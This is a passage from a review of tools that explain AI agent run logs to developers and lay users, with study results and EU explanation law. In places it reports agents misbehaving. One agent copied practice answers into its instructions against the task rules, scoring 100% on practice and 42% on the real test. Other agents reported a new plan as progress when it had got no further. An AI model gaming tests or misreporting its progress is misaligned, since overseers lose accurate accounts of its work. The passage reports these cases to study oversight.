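Experts don't necessarily want to see everything. For *DiLLS* (2026), Sheng, Yang and colleagues interviewed eight people who had built multi-agent systems (a startup founder, two product developers and five doctoral students). All eight found the records mentally demanding to interpret. They wanted an overview before the details, and they needed different overviews at different times. One, for example, sometimes wanted to see how the plans had changed and at other times what had happened within a single plan.

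The resulting tool has three layers: the plans, the actions in each plan and the individual operations. Twelve developers used it to diagnose one failed run, and used a simpler version that showed only the operations to diagnose another.

| Measure | Operations only | Three layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures found per person in 20 minutes | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Share of failures that all three people on a case found | 20% | 58% |
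| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 4.50 |

The layers helped most with problems in the plan and with actions that the agents had skipped. Sheng and colleagues asked participants to support each failure with evidence, but they had no answer key, so some of the extra failures may have been wrong. The higher agreement is also ambiguous, because the tool marks certain actions as failed and may have led everyone to those actions.

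Part of the summary is the agents' own account of their progress. One participant noticed that the agents counted a new plan as progress even though it had got no further than the old one. A developer can use a false report like that as a clue to the fault, but a lay user would be more likely to believe it.

Researchers who leave agents working for hours have a similar problem. Before building Atlas, Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 such researchers, and all of them had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. When Atlas was tested, 13 of the 14 participants said they usually skim an agent's output, and two said they read it from beginning to end. Skimming is understandable, since the runs in the test produced an average of 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments,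 in 84 minutes.

Atlas draws the run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Branches represent the directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected, and the user can open each one to read the recorded reason. Participants' median rating for understanding these decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary log in the comparison display. The log contained the same decisions, but participants often could not find them, which may explain the lower rating. Eight participants used the postponed and rejected directions as ideas for what to try next.

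The tree helped less with questions that required scientific judgement, such as whether a finding really answered the research question. Some participants found both displays equally useful for those questions. Three found it easier to keep their place in the ordinary display, though two of them said this was because they were still learning to use the tree.

A family might benefit from seeing one such branch, "Dual Plus membership, $199: not chosen", but would not need the rest of the tree. The branch would exist only if the agent had recorded the alternative.

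### Tools for mixed groups, and who tested them

Four recent tools come closer to serving people with different skills. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh et al., 2025) is aimed at users with "diverse AI expertise", and *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) is aimed at both developers and their non-technical colleagues. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn et al., 2026) and *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei et al., 2026) present agent records more visually, mainly for people who already work with agents.

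| Tool | Who tested it | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XAgen | 8 people from the researchers' organisation, with varying experience of building AI | Higher ratings than raw logs and a commercial monitoring tool |
| Joshi's explanations | 10 developers, and 10 people from product management, design and data annotation | Higher accuracy than raw traces in both groups |
| AgentGUI | 8 people, a "rather homogeneous" group | 93% correct against 80%, and 90 seconds per question against 145 |
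| VibeTrace, from Yan, Lei and colleagues | 20 people with experience of coding agents | 95% correct against 76%, and 44 seconds per question against 100 |

None of these groups represents the general public. Half of Joshi's participants come closest to lay users, but even they worked alongside technical teams.

XAgen turns a log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. A language model judges each result against the goal, and a ring around each box shows how often that part has succeeded. Only two of the 12 people interviewed for its design were subject experts with limited knowledge of AI. In the test, participants had to improve badly configured agents by editing their configuration files, which is a developer's job. The feature that lets subject experts comment on results was rated least useful, perhaps because the 20-minute sessions were too short for participants to benefit from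 it.

Some participants copied the judge's reasons straight into their new instructions, and one called its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". The study collected only ratings, so it can't show whether the judge was right or whether the agents improved. Wang and colleagues plan to measure how long people take to find errors and how accurately they correct them.

Joshi's system sorts each failure of a coding agent into a category, such as misunderstanding the problem. It then produces a flowchart, a written explanation and recommended fixes. Each participant saw one failed run in each of three forms: the raw trace, the trace with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and the system's display.

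| Measure | Raw trace | With chatbot explanation | New display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers: accuracy on the root cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical staff: accuracy on the root cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Developers: confidence (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Non-technical staff: confidence (1 to 7) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

With the new display, the non-technical staff did much better than developers did with the raw trace, and the gap between the groups shrank from 24 points to 13. The result is less impressive because the display names the root cause in plain words, so the question partly tests whether people can read an explanation and repeat it. The program that sorts the failures classified 26 of the 32 correctly, and the study doesn't report how people responded to a wrong explanation. The accuracy figures must also include partial credit, because each group had ten people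 who saw one failure per display, and all-or-nothing scoring would have produced only multiples of 10 points.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. A table attributes one of 32 failures to planning, but the discussion puts the share at 43.8%. Many of the recommended fixes are also of little use outside a technical team. Eighteen of the 32 agents ran out of attempts without making progress, and a common remedy is to raise the limit, which a product manager can ask a colleague to do but a customer usually can't.

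AgentGUI, which shows each agent at a desk in a pixel-art office, looks the most approachable of the four, but Zhao and colleagues built it for researchers and developers who run many agents at once. Study participants received guidance on where to look and answered factual questions about finished runs, such as how long a stage took or which files the agent had produced. The results show that people can find facts faster in a well-organised record.

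Oversight often depends on noticing a problem without being asked about it. In one run in that study, the agent copied the answers to its practice questions into its instructions, which the task prohibited. It then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. A study that asks set questions can't show whether a user would have noticed this without being asked.

AgentGUI also has an automatic manager that breaks a task into criteria, checks the agent's work against them and tells it to continue if something is missing. One such check raised a small model's completion rate from 44% to 78% and a larger model's from 92% to 98%. This may help lay users more than any display, since they don't have to do anything. But the experiment counted a task as complete if the required files existed, so a file containing the $191 would have passed.

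VibeTrace draws each action of a coding agent as an icon, which is larger if the action took longer and red if the action failed. Users can return to an earlier action and continue in a different direction. In a study, 20 participants each answered five questions with this display and five with an ordinary log, including questions about the causes of errors. They gave 95 correct answers out of 100 with VibeTrace and 76 with the log.

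One of the eight expert users who tried the whole system found three red icons in a run. The first marked a temporary limit on web searches, which did no harm. The other two both appeared because the agent had no permission to write files. The expert could tell which problem mattered and how to fix it, but a lay user would have no way to rank the three icons. In the aquarium run, such a display might mark nothing red, because the search itself worked.

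Another expert's experience is more encouraging for lay users. The agent had built an application without asking about its style, and the expert disliked the result. The expert returned to the point just before the build and told the agent to settle the design first, and it then asked several questions. VibeTrace saved the lesson as a rule, and in a later project the agent asked about the design before it began. A shopping agent could similarly learn to ask where a family lives, so the family would have to correct it only once.

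### Whether expertise protects people from mistakes

The gap between Joshi's two groups on the raw trace suggests that expertise helps, and programming skill appeared to help people repair hidden defects in an agent's code. But experienced people still made many mistakes. Joshi's developers earned less than half the available credit with the raw trace, and VibeTrace's participants, all of whom had used coding agents, got about a quarter of the questions wrong with the ordinary log.

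Kaur et al. (2024) report that in several older studies of tools for explaining predictions, both machine learning practitioners and lay users misused the tools, trusted them too much, and could not judge the data or the model accurately even with the extra information. Experts may be at greater risk in one respect, because a technical chart looks like something they should understand. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) noted signs that people with and without a technical background differed in how understandable they found the same explanations and how much confidence they had in them. It proposed comparing groups such as engineers and passengers of self-driving cars, but a difference in confidence would not show which group was right.

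Knowledge of the subject can matter as much as knowledge of AI. One researcher interviewed by Suh and colleagues knew the field well enough to find a result suspicious, and caught a single faulty line of code that had invalidated the experiment. Another confirmed that the agent had followed the plan and only later found an error in how it had done so.

Experience seems to make people more sceptical of an agent's account of itself. Yan, Lei and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had used coding agents for more than a year, including two product managers and two designers. The interviewees questioned the reliability of summaries written by agents, which often describe actions without evidence, and preferred displays based on the agent's observable actions.

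Another reason not to apply the results for expert tools to lay users is that participants in the studies led by Epperson, by Sheng and by Joshi started with runs that had already failed. A developer's work often starts the same way, with a complaint or a failed test. The family has no such signal. It has to suspect a mistake before it can ask why the agent made it, and a tool that is excellent at locating faults may do nothing to raise that suspicion.

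### One record with several views, or separate tools

A company could keep one record of each run and present it differently to each audience. *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that produces explanations at several levels from the same log. The prototype works with an older kind of agent whose program explicitly stores its beliefs, desires and intentions.

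| Reader | Level of the account | What it might contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The program's operations | A belief added, a plan selected, an action finished |
| Designer | Beliefs, desires and intentions | What the agent took to be true and which goal it pursued |
| End user | The subject of the task | The room was too hot, so the system turned on the cooling |

Each higher level combines events from the level below. For example, when the program removes one belief and adds another, the designer sees a single change of belief. Each account is also self-contained, so a reader doesn't need the more technical ones.

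The main advantage of a shared record is consistency. If a customer complains about a $30 price, the customer and the developer can look at the same event, the customer in plain language and the developer in full detail. With separate records, the customer's summary could attribute the price to the aquarium while the developer's log recorded it as a guess, and possibly nobody would compare the two.

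The approach is harder to apply to agents based on language models, which do not store beliefs in a form that fixed rules can translate. Another model has to infer what the agent treated as true, and it can get this wrong. Any gap in a shared record, such as the empty residency box, also appears in every account made from it.

Different views of one run also cannot replace every specialised tool, because an inspector has to search across thousands of runs and a developer has to change messages and try again. Their access should also differ, because a full record may contain card numbers, private messages or details of other people. An inspector who is counting guessed prices, for example, does not need to know which family wanted to visit the aquarium.

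It is probably best to keep one protected record and build separate tools on it for each audience. The record would hold the actions, results, requests and permissions that all three audiences rely on. It would also need entries that mainly benefit lay users, such as the agent's assumptions and the alternatives it rejected, because a log made only for debugging may omit them. Users' corrections could then be added to the record. If the family answers that it does live in Washington, the developer can use that correction to learn how often the agent's default is wrong, and an inspector can count such cases.

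### What European law requires for each audience

European law already separates these audiences to some extent. People affected by certain decisions have a right to an explanation, organisations that use high-risk systems have a right to instructions, and authorities have access to technical records. The EU's AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a "deployer", and its "high-risk" category includes many systems for hiring, education and credit scoring.

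| Audience | Rule | What the audience can obtain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| Person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
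| Deployer of a high-risk system | AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, known risks and output |
| Authority | AI Act, Articles 11, 12 and 21 | Technical documentation and automatically generated logs |

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified the GDPR right to an explanation in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

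The Court suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the contrastive explanation that Miller found people usually want. An applicant learns more from "With two more years at the same address, you would have been accepted" than from a page of weights, though an expert inspector might need the weights to check whether the statement is true.

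The GDPR has applied since 2018, so people can already rely on this right. The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of its high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The GDPR is therefore the firmer basis in December 2026 for someone who wants an automated decision explained.

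Neither right to an explanation would normally cover the aquarium answer, because a price comparison is advice to the family, not a decision about them with legal or similarly serious effects. If a lender's automated system refused the same family a loan, the lender would have to explain the refusal, but neither duty applies when an agent costs them $50 by overlooking a cheaper membership.
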